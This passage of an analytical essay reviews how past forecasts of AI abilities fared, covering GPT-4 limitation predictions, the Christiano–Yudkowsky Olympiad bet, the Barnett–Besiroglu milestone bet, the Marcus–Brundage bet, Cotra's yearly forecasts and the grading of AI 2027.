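Forecasters were right that tokenisation makes work with individual letters harder, and GPT-4 still had trouble with it in 2023. When a user asked for a word made from the letters of "Croatia", it offered "carotid", which needs a D, and missed "aortic". But forecasters were wrong to expect this handicap to stop the model from reversing a sentence. Bing misplaced only a few letters when it reversed the Nikes sentence.

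The forecast about the date failed because it didn't specify whether tools and added information were allowed. Without such a rule, a forecast of what a network can't do also depends on what its developer connects to it. Two other forecasters in the thread anticipated this problem. The person who predicted wrong middle digits in multiplication conceded in advance that the forecast would fail if "GPT-4" included a program for running code, and the string forecaster said the same about reversing text.

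Weak prompts explain several other results. GPT-3 itself gave a much better answer about the chess variant once a user added to the prompt which kinds of answer would be too simple or too vague. Another forecaster thought GPT-4 would fail if told that "mouse" means "world" and then asked whether a mouse or a rat is bigger. GPT-3 answered correctly in 2 of 15 attempts, and without the instruction it answered "rat" all 15 times. The instruction was therefore already having some effect, and the two successes were a better guide to the next model than the 13 failures. A GPT model later solved the problem by first rewriting the question with the new word.

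It is harder to attribute the failed forecasts about GPT-4 to new training methods, because OpenAI didn't describe the model's training in detail. The person who made the string forecast found Bing's success quite impressive, unless OpenAI had trained it on reversed text. New methods matter more for forecasts that GPT-4's limits would last. *The Limitations of GPT-4* separates shortcomings caused by engineering and data choices, which it predicts developers will soon overcome, from more fundamental ones caused by the architecture and training setup. After rumours of a new OpenAI method called Q* emerged just before publication, the author dropped the conclusion that very short timelines to general AI seemed unlikely. Reasoning models, which changed the training but not the architecture, arrived the following year.

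### The order in which abilities appear

In *gpt-4 prediction*, written in the last weeks of 2022, the blogger nostalgebraist declined to list tasks GPT-4 would be unable to do, arguing that nobody could make specific forecasts about it in "more than a trivially informed" way. Larger models almost never do worse on a task, but there are few other regular patterns in how abilities change with size. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, some abilities improved smoothly with size while others stayed at zero and then appeared suddenly. A change of wording, or a slightly different test of the same ability, could determine whether a model seemed to have it.

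According to nostalgebraist, the order in which abilities appear also has little to do with how hard the tasks seem to people. GPT-3 was large enough to translate very skillfully between many languages but still couldn't do fairly simple arithmetic. Neither GPT-3 nor ChatGPT could understand Morse code. Morse code seemed ideal for Algon's thread because it is unimpressive and every earlier GPT had failed at it. Nostalgebraist expected some larger model to learn it, but had no reason to think that model would have to be larger than GPT-4. The evidence came only from models that had failed, so it didn't show how much larger a model had to be. On this view, a correct guess that GPT-4 would fail at Morse code would have shown nothing about the forecaster or GPT-4.

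Marcus, who thought much less of language models, similarly complained in an essay on GPT-4 that there was "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on". This is a strong argument against forecasts based only on past failures, but a weaker one against forecasts based on how the models work. Arithmetic seems easier than translation to a person, but it requires several steps that depend on one another, and GPT-3's tokeniser split numbers into uneven groups of digits. The Twenty Questions forecast also shows that someone could identify a lasting weakness in advance.

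A companion thread from the same month supports nostalgebraist's view that human impressions of difficulty are of little help in forecasting what models can do. In *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?*, the user bayesed asked for impressive feats that GPT-4 had about a 5% chance of managing. One commenter expected an AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem within five years. Another, with a background in mathematics, replied that this would be truly shocking even within a decade, and guessed that dominating humanity would be easier for an AI. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, came four years later, in September 2026.

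After rejecting specific forecasts, nostalgebraist predicted more generally that GPT-4 would not be very useful for at least a year. Because nobody knew how to apply such models, nostalgebraist expected businesses to use it for roughly the same work as GPT-3, and about as much. The post gives examples of what would refute this, such as an interface that writes publishable novels or does everything expected of a junior programmer. GPT-4 did neither in its first year. But nostalgebraist later added that OpenAI expected dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and especially 2024, and that either this projection or the prediction would come true, but not both. Revenue did grow dramatically, so the forecast passed one test and failed the other, although the post says it should be easy to tell afterwards who was right.

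### McAleese's forecast of an average score

McAleese tried to predict GPT-4's overall performance rather than its individual failures. In February 2023, a month before the release, McAleese estimated how much computation its training would take and used scaling laws to convert this into a loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Earlier models' losses had a roughly linear relationship with their MMLU scores, so McAleese used a straight line to predict that GPT-4 would score 79.4%. It scored 86.4%.

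Some of the inputs were further off than the result:

| | Predicted | Actual or later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2023 | March 2023 |
| Training computation (operations) | 5.63 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Weights | 175 billion | 300 billion to 1 trillion |
| Input | Text only | Text and images |
| MMLU | 79.4% | 86.4% |

McAleese had underestimated the computation by a factor of about four and assumed no significant advances in algorithms. Either could explain why the predicted score was too low. OpenAI didn't publish a comparable figure for the loss, so it can't be used to determine the cause. McAleese worked backwards from the actual MMLU score and got a loss of about 1.85, compared with a prediction of 1.87. If that is right, an error of about 1% in the predicted loss led to an error of seven points in the predicted score.

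McAleese calculated that the forecast was off by 8.1% of the true score and called it fairly accurate. A commenter objected that GPT-4 got 13.6% of the questions wrong, while McAleese had predicted 20.6%, or about 50% more mistakes. Comparing error rates is more informative near the top of a scale. For example, aircraft that complete 99% of flights safely are far more dangerous than aircraft that complete 99.99999% safely. McAleese replied that GPT-3 had scored only 43.9%, so nobody could have known beforehand that GPT-4 would score near the top.

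How accurate McAleese's forecast looks also depends on the starting point. GPT-4 scored 42.5 points higher than GPT-3, and McAleese had predicted a gain of 35.5. But a specially trained version of Google's PaLM already held the record at 75.2%. GPT-4 beat that record by 11.2 points, while McAleese had predicted a margin of 4.2.

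## Bets between researchers

Most people who listed what GPT-4 would be unable to do had nothing at stake, and several of their claims were too vague to grade. Before two people can bet, they have to agree on what would count as winning, and each has a reason to look for loopholes in the terms. Public bets on AI reasoning have therefore been easier to settle than most forecasts, although it has been harder to work out what the winners were right about.

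### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write full proofs for three problems. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Roughly the top 8% win gold, so the score needed depends on how everyone else does. Epoch AI (2025) found that four solved problems were enough for gold in three of the previous ten contests, while the other seven required five.

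In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued online about how AI would progress. Christiano, an alignment researcher, had pioneered training AI from human feedback. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Christiano thought progress would mostly follow existing trends, while Yudkowsky thought trends might continue or break, and that people usually found the right trend line only afterwards. Christiano wanted predictions on record so that in five years they wouldn't both claim events had confirmed their view.

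Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a question that they disagreed on and that would be settled soon. Yudkowsky thought the economy was more likely to double within some four-year period before the end of the world if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first.

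Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how soon an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky suspected that theorem proving could advance quickly if more people worked on it. Existing methods looked odd to him, as if they lacked one key idea, which might already be in a paper he hadn't read. He would not have been surprised by startling headlines in 2023 and a gold in 2024. Christiano planned to extend the trend in the published scores of GPT-f, an early theorem prover from OpenAI, while allowing for larger models and easy improvements. On that basis, he put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, and of gold by the end of 2025 at under 4%.

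Christiano, who had been at the IMO in 2008, then went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and considered how a very impressive theorem prover would have done. He judged gold unlikely in four, hard but possible in four, and within reach in two. This was much better than he had expected, because in many years a program could win gold without solving the hardest problems. He raised his probability of gold from 4% to 8% and kept 4% as his probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

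In February 2022, Christiano published the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky had given AI at least a 16% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him. Yudkowsky gave no figure for AI solving the hardest problem. The bet covered the contests from 2022 to 2025, with only credibility at stake.

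### Why gold was the noisier test

Christiano mainly believed that machines would struggle with the hardest Olympiad problems, especially unusual ones that fit no standard method. People who can solve those problems usually win gold, but a machine could win gold without solving them. A program can turn most geometry problems into systems of equations and work through the algebra. Many inequalities and equations in whole numbers also have mechanical solutions that would take a contestant far too long.

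One reader, who had served on the jury of a similar but harder contest, gave the 2015 IMO as an example. Its five easiest problems were two in geometry, an easy one in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), one equation in whole numbers and one for an unknown function. A specialised program might have scored 35 points on these while being far from able to solve the sixth. With four contests to try, a machine was fairly likely to get one that suited it.

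The hardest problem was also difficult to define. Christiano counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In those cases he used problem 3. Readers objected that the hardest problem for people could still be easy for a machine. Christiano then guessed there was a 10% chance that a three-variable inequality would be the hardest problem in one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. Multiplying these gives 5%, more than the 4% he had forecast for all kinds of problems combined. He noticed this but didn't change his forecast.

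### One bit against an eighth

Christiano measured the credit at stake with the log score. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit,

and if none did, Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much without one.

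Despite the unequal stakes, Christiano and Yudkowsky each expected to come out slightly ahead. Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1 ≈ 0.04 bits by his own probabilities, and Yudkowsky's was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 bits by his. At that rate, even the one with the better probabilities would need about twenty such bets, on unrelated questions, to expect a lead of one bit. Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better, but they had found only this one.

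A reader thought that doubling anyone's credibility was far too much for a question neither man had spent much time on, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed. The formula compares two probabilities, but a few hours' thought about Olympiad problems is only loosely connected to a theory of how AI will develop.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden leap to very powerful AI from 30% to 50%. A silver medal would change neither. Few forecasters say in advance how much a result would change their views, and because he did, readers could see how much he thought the question mattered.

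### How the bet came out

Google's AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, and its companion system for geometry solved four of the six Olympiad problems in 2024. They scored 28 points, enough for a silver medal, though they took several days instead of the nine hours contestants get. One of the four was problem 6, which almost no contestant had solved. But under Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem, problem 3 counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof had failed to solve problem 3.

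Before the 2025 contest, Christiano set out his conditions for conceding in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. A company had to announce credibly that an AI built before 15 July had solved enough problems without relying on partial credit. The system could write many candidate proofs, but it had to choose for itself which one to submit for each problem and finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report whichever won. At the time, traders put the chance of an AI winning gold at 45%.

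Language models from Google and OpenAI then reached the gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, for 35 points out of 42, exactly the score needed for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had not entered officially, so it had three former medallists grade each proof and required them to agree. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that OpenAI's model worked without external aids and that a team of three had started the project only a few months before.

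The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results with those of contestants, because students would also do much better if six of them could work together and their team leader submitted only the best answer. He declined to comment on scores from companies that had not disclosed their methods in advance. His warning is a good reason for caution in ranking the models against students, but it matters less for the bet, since Christiano had allowed a system to make parallel attempts.

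A commenter on the original post reported that the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not very clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and none did. But the bet was about gold, so Yudkowsky won his bit. Christiano's 4% forecast for the hardest problem also did well, but it gained him nothing against Yudkowsky, who had not given a competing probability.

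### How much the medal revealed

After the contest, Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the problems had given the models little chance to show anything new. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of IMO problems in steps of five. The five problems the models solved were rated 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal". Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The models therefore won gold by solving problems no harder than those AI had already solved, and the sixth was harder than any AI had solved.

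The proofs supported the same conclusion. Problem 1 is about sets of straight lines that cover a triangle of points. A person can see that, in all but the smallest case, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller version of the same problem, so solving the smallest case solves them all. The models proved this step with paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they couldn't picture it. They solved problem 3 by trying the obvious approach, as contestants did.

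Epoch AI did find progress in reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. No program can check a proof written in ordinary language, so the proofs were some evidence that models could meet a standard that experts recognise but can't easily automate.

Epoch AI's own forecast shows how awkward this kind of question is. Before the contest, Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric" and gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or problem 6, or find a creative solution. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hardest, but in 2025 it was unusually easy and the models solved it. The forecast therefore failed as worded, although Epoch AI saw no creativity in the answers.

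Yudkowsky still deserves credit, because Epoch AI was asking what the medal added to what people already knew in the summer of 2025, whereas the bet compared forecasts made more than three years earlier. An event that a forecaster gave an 8% chance carries log₂(1 ÷ 0.08) ≈ 3.6 bits of surprise. The market price had already risen to 45% by the eve of the contest, which accounts for about 2.5 of those bits, and the medal supplied the remaining 1.15. Most of the surprise had come from earlier progress, as Epoch AI argued, but Yudkowsky's forecast beat Christiano's by one bit because he gave the outcome twice the probability.

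That bit partly reflects luck. The IMO usually has two hard problems, and if the models had failed both, they would have solved only four, which wins gold in some years but not in most. But Christiano had allowed for lucky years, and they were the main reason his forecast was as high as 8%. His larger mistake was to worry mostly about a specialised theorem prover winning in an easy year, and to think it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems.

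Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. A well-calibrated forecaster should see progress that fast about one time in ten, so this was a moderate miss. He also suspected that he overestimated the difficulty of tasks he knew well. The bet was also unrepresentative of his opinions, because Yudkowsky had picked the one he disagreed with most. When two people compare many probabilities and bet on the widest gap, they are likely to choose a question on which one of them has made an unusually large error.

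Several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the next contest, the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, as Cotra's newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports. Luck is a poor explanation for these scores, which required solving the hardest problem. Christiano's 4% forecast had held until its deadline but would have failed if the deadline had been a year later. The belief behind it, that such problems are very hard for machines, was right about the models of 2025 but was little help in predicting how long the problems would stay hard.

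The original argument remains mostly unresolved. Christiano had said in advance that the result would reveal little about whether AI progress is continuous in fields where many people work, because few had worked on theorem proving and there was almost no trend to extend. After the gold medals, one reader admitted to having lost track of what the disagreement was about.

### Seven milestones

In April 2022, a forum post put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at more than 30%, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* by offering to bet up to $1,000. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026, at even odds, or by 1 January 2030, at 3:1 odds in their favour.

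Two people accepted. Tomás B. put up $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger put up $1,500 against $500 on the later one.

Critics objected that the odds didn't contradict the post. Someone risking $1,500 to win $500 has to be more than 75% sure of winning, and someone betting at even odds has to be more than 50% sure. A person who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance had no obvious reason to accept either offer. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning the 2030 bet to break even, and Barnett expected to lose it. The two replied that their milestones fell well short of general AI, so anyone who thought general AI might be close should consider two of the milestones quite likely.

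The offer looks even less sceptical when the milestones are considered together. If each of the seven independently had about a 23% chance of happening by 2026, the chance of at least two happening would be about even. Someone betting against them could therefore think each one unlikely and still expect to lose. Correlation between the milestones would lower the chance of getting two, so a forecaster would have to take it into account.

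Money is also a poor incentive for people who expect a catastrophe, because they may not live to spend it. Even if they survived, Helm-Burger's side of the bet would return 33% after almost eight years, or less than 4% a year. Several readers suggested the arrangement Yudkowsky used in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, in which the person who doubts the catastrophe pays at once and the other pays back more if the date passes without one.

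### The concessions

In mid-2022, a Google model did far better than expected on MATH, a set of school competition problems and one of the seven milestones. Barnett downloaded the problems and found that many needed only routine methods. The previous record of 6.9% had made the test look very hard, but it came from a version of GPT-2, an old and small model. Barnett's estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet fell to about 50%.

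Barnett conceded voluntarily on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu did the same on 23 December. Barnett didn't think the bet was lost yet, but expected any win to depend on a technicality. For instance, GPT-4 had a high average on MMLU but might not have passed 80% on each of the test's 57 subjects, as the terms required. One person who accepted the payment reserved the right to return it if progress turned out to be slow.

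Barnett's retrospective criticised almost every milestone:

| Milestone | Barnett's later view | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | Guessing already gets 25%, and scores were rising quickly | Unclear; a high average isn't enough |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine | Met |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems, first try | Wrong programs can pass the tests | Unclear |
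| IMO gold | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty | Met in July 2025 |
| Over 10³⁰ operations, or $1 billion of hardware, for one training run | The existing trend would get there | Depends on how one reads "cost" |
| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably at human speed | Probably still a good prediction | Apparently not met |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Not a very long distance | Apparently not met |

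The two milestones that were clearly met are both reasoning tasks, and they were enough to decide both bets. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on a 500-problem sample of MATH in January 2025, and the Olympiad gold followed six months later.

The terms make the other two reasoning tests harder to settle. A single MMLU subject with a faulty answer key could keep even an excellent model below 80%. The APPS milestone needed a published score on that test, which developers had little reason to produce once they had moved on to newer tests. The hardware milestone is ambiguous because the short version of the terms suggests counting the purchase price of the chips, while the detailed version suggests counting the cost of renting them. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $2.5 billion to buy at $25,000 each, but about $430 million to rent for three months at $2 per chip per hour.

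The results for the physical tasks were different. The dishwashing milestone required a public demonstration with an error rate below 1%, and the driving milestone required Tesla to publish its own error rates, including mistakes that a human driver had prevented. In the retrospective, Barnett was probably too harsh about the driving forecast, which looks better in hindsight than the mathematics forecasts.

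The bet was a response to a post whose author anticipated this split. Barnett and Besiroglu doubted that general AI could be close while robots still couldn't wash dishes. The author replied in April 2022 that driving and handling objects, unlike writing software, require extremely good models of the physical world, and that AI seemed far more likely to solve mathematics problems. The author later retracted the post as unconstructive, but this part of the argument has held up well.

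Barnett's early concession also makes the forecast look worse than it was. More than two years passed before a second milestone was clearly met. If the 2025 Olympiad had contained two very hard problems, the even-odds bet might have depended on the disputed milestones. Traders on the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point gave the pair an 8% chance, which suggests that few people expected them to win through loopholes.

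One reader took the concession as confirmation that AI would become dangerous within a few years. Barnett disagreed. In response to the events of those two years, Barnett had moved the median date for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047. This was a large change, but still far from the view in the post. Barnett saw a huge gap between passing benchmarks and transforming an economy, and the bet had tested only whether AI could pass benchmarks.

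### A puzzle with four symbols

Victor Taelin, a programmer who builds programming languages, made a narrower claim in April 2024. Taelin posted a puzzle on X and said that GPT models would never solve it. It uses four symbols, A#, #A, B# and #B, and applies a rule whenever two neighbours have their # signs facing each other:

| Neighbours | Replace with |
|---|---|
| A# #A | nothing |
| B# #B | nothing |
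| A# #B | #B A# |
| B# #A | #A B# |

In the puzzle A# #B B# #A, swapping the first pair gives #B A# B# #A, and then swapping the last pair gives #B A# #A B#. The two middle symbols now cancel, leaving #B B#. Their # signs face outwards, so the puzzle is finished.

Taelin believed that language models could not learn a new problem outside their training data or sustain a long chain of reasoning, and offered $10,000 to anyone who could prove this wrong with a prompt. Someone did so within about two days using Claude 3 Opus, and Taelin admitted the mistake and paid.

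The theory of written steps did not support "never". Each rewriting step depends only on two neighbouring symbols, so a model that writes out the whole row after every step can follow the rules one at a time. There is also a shortcut, because A's and B's pass through each other unchanged. A solver can treat A# as an opening bracket and #A as a closing one, cross out the matching pairs, and do the same for B. The models did fail with Taelin's first prompts, but those failures reflected the prompting more than the models' ability.

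Taelin later erred in the opposite direction, offering to bet up to $100,000 that Taelin's own company would have general AI by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. General AI was defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as Taelin could.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage is still open. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had left OpenAI two months before they agreed the terms on 30 December 2024. As Marcus and Brundage set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by then:

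1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text
3. Write obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction
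8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. Translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

If AI manages eight, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. Both pledged to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the outcome decides only who picks the charity. At 10-to-1 odds, someone who cared only about the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to take Brundage's side. Marcus would have had reason to accept even if he thought his chance of losing was as high as 91%, and the announcement warns readers not to infer his confidence from the odds.

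They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. This avoids the mixture in Barnett and Besiroglu's list. They also allowed up to about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, since a system might be able to do something that no company had bothered to try. Separate systems built for single tasks don't count.

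The threshold makes the bet harder for Brundage than the list suggests, because AI must complete at least eight of the ten tasks. Seven are things that competent adults or specialists do, or that models were already approaching. The other three are the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, and AI must complete at least one of these even if it manages all the rest. In an early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 people gave Marcus an 83% chance.

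They later made the tenth task easier after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. Ernest Davis, who first proposed the task, agreed to test AI on 20 papers that rely only on results already in formal libraries or within a limited amount of further reading, and the AI must translate all 20 correctly. By late 2026, models were regularly producing computer-checked versions of their own research proofs, so this task looks achievable. The video games also look much easier after GPT-6 Astra's success in ARC-AGI-3, although the bet covers "almost any" game, not only puzzles.

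Other tasks are further from settled. The large software projects that Greenblatt tried in early 2026 still had bugs, and Planned Obsolescence described AI agents' writing as poor in August, which makes success on the Pulitzer and Oscar tasks look less likely. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The bet lets several systems share the work, so that forecast could be correct even if AI systems together could do more than four tasks.

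The ninth task may now be Brundage's best chance among the three hardest. It requires Nobel-caliber discoveries that shift a paradigm, made "with little or no human involvement". OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which most mathematicians would consider an important result. But there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the solution built on a strategy devised by people. Marcus and Brundage left such questions to a panel of judges with broad discretion, who may take months after the deadline to decide.

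## Yearly forecasts scored after the fact

A bet usually settles only one question. Some forecasters publish a batch of predictions each winter and score them a year later. Readers then see many judgments that one person made on the same day, but forecasters usually score their own predictions.

### Benchmarks and revenue in 2025

On 13 December 2024, Ajeya Cotra answered a survey by the forecasting organisation Sage about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Sage decided the outcomes, so she could not score her own forecasts leniently. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she reported that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where the top score rose from about 2% to about 24% a week after she answered, when OpenAI announced o3.

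Cotra did much worse on revenue. She predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annual revenue of about $17 billion, calculated as December's revenue times twelve. Sage put the actual figure at $30.5 billion. Cotra noted that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful the models will be.

Much of the error may come from the starting figure. Cotra multiplied Sage's estimate for the end of 2024, $4.5 billion, by her expected growth factor of about 3.8, which gave about $17 billion. A friend later put the 2024 figure at about $6.4 billion. With that baseline, the same growth would have given $24 billion, and her forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.8. The definition of revenue mattered just as much. The three companies' total revenue for 2025 was very close to $17 billion, so her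 forecast would have been nearly exact if scored against the year's total.

For December 2026 she predicted $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July. Her median will probably be too low again, but by much less.

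### The 24-hour time horizon

In January 2026, Cotra also predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported by year's end would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Continuing the trend since 2019 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, but she predicted more because recent growth might have been faster.

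By early March, Cotra considered her forecast of 24 hours much too conservative. METR, where she now works, had estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and that model came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Going from 4.8 hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had already happened. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the uncertainty was so wide, but the results on individual tasks also suggested that her forecast was too low. As she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026), METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if a time horizon that long could be measured.

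In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, which was much closer to the forecast she had abandoned than to its replacement.

This doesn't settle which judgment was better, because METR had changed the tasks. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, a 12-hour horizon in February would have grown to about 68 hours by November. Either the 12 hours was too high, which is possible given its interval, or the new tasks are harder than old ones of the same length. Cotra explicitly allowed for new tasks in her January forecast, so it can be scored on the 27 hours. Her March guess was about tasks like the old ones, and METR no longer has enough of those to test it.

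Cotra also suspected that very long horizons might not be very informative. Several people can usefully divide up a month-long project, but not a one-hour bug fix, and many projects that would take one person a year may be collections of shorter ones. If so, a model that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the pieces. A modest gain in ability would then sharply raise its measured horizon. She expected this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

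### Ten tasks at 80% and 20%

Cotra's January list also had two tasks in each of five categories. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier one by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. In August she scored all ten in Planned Obsolescence, five months early:

| Category | Task at 80% | August verdict | Task at 20% | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not yet |
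| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a text game or visual novel as good as an admired one | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous, but done "in spirit" |

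Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, game play and game design were a bit ahead, and logistics and video were roughly on track. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, so that a year of expected progress takes eight or nine months.

Her Brier score may not reflect any of this, because a yes-or-no forecast with a deadline is scored the same however early the event comes. Given her probabilities, a calibrated forecaster would expect AI to manage four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones. That will be the exact result if someone makes the four-minute film by December, nobody documents a birthday party, and the mathematics paper counts. Her score would then be 0.16, the same as a calibrated forecaster would expect.

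Several verdicts were also judgment calls, and Cotra delegated much of the work to two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone publicising it. Sol did not, and Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer. Fable also counted the short film as done at first, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

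How to score her forecast about the mathematics paper depended on what she had meant by it. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper alone. She decided that she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. OpenAI's October manuscripts weaken the objection, although posting a manuscript is easier than getting it into a top journal.

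Cotra chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, but she warned that this also makes them easier for AI. The wedding is the task most like ordinary work because it involves negotiating with vendors and handling changes of plan, and she thought agents' poor reliability and judgment would hurt them badly on it. She therefore didn't automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme outcomes, such as the 10% she had given in January to AI taking over nearly all AI research by the end of the year. Some people whose views she respected had told her in January that she was too bullish, but on mathematics she turned out to be too cautious.

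### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company and then improves to superintelligence, all during 2027. The group scores such a scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace, then lengthening or shortening the rest of the timeline to match.

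According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace by the end of 2025:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
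| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | 1.9 times by the end of 2026 | Behind pace |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace |

The SWE-bench forecast was the worst of these. The record was 72% when the group made the forecast, so the best model gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points. The speed-up of research was behind mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. METR had run a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

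The 65% also depends on how the group averaged. Seven of its fifteen predictions were about computing power, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Because the group considers computing power less informative about AI's abilities, it preferred to count each category equally, which gives 58% to 66% and makes its forecast look worse.

Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the group's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on its published graph, which contained an error. The published curve seems the fairer test, since readers could not have known about the other one.

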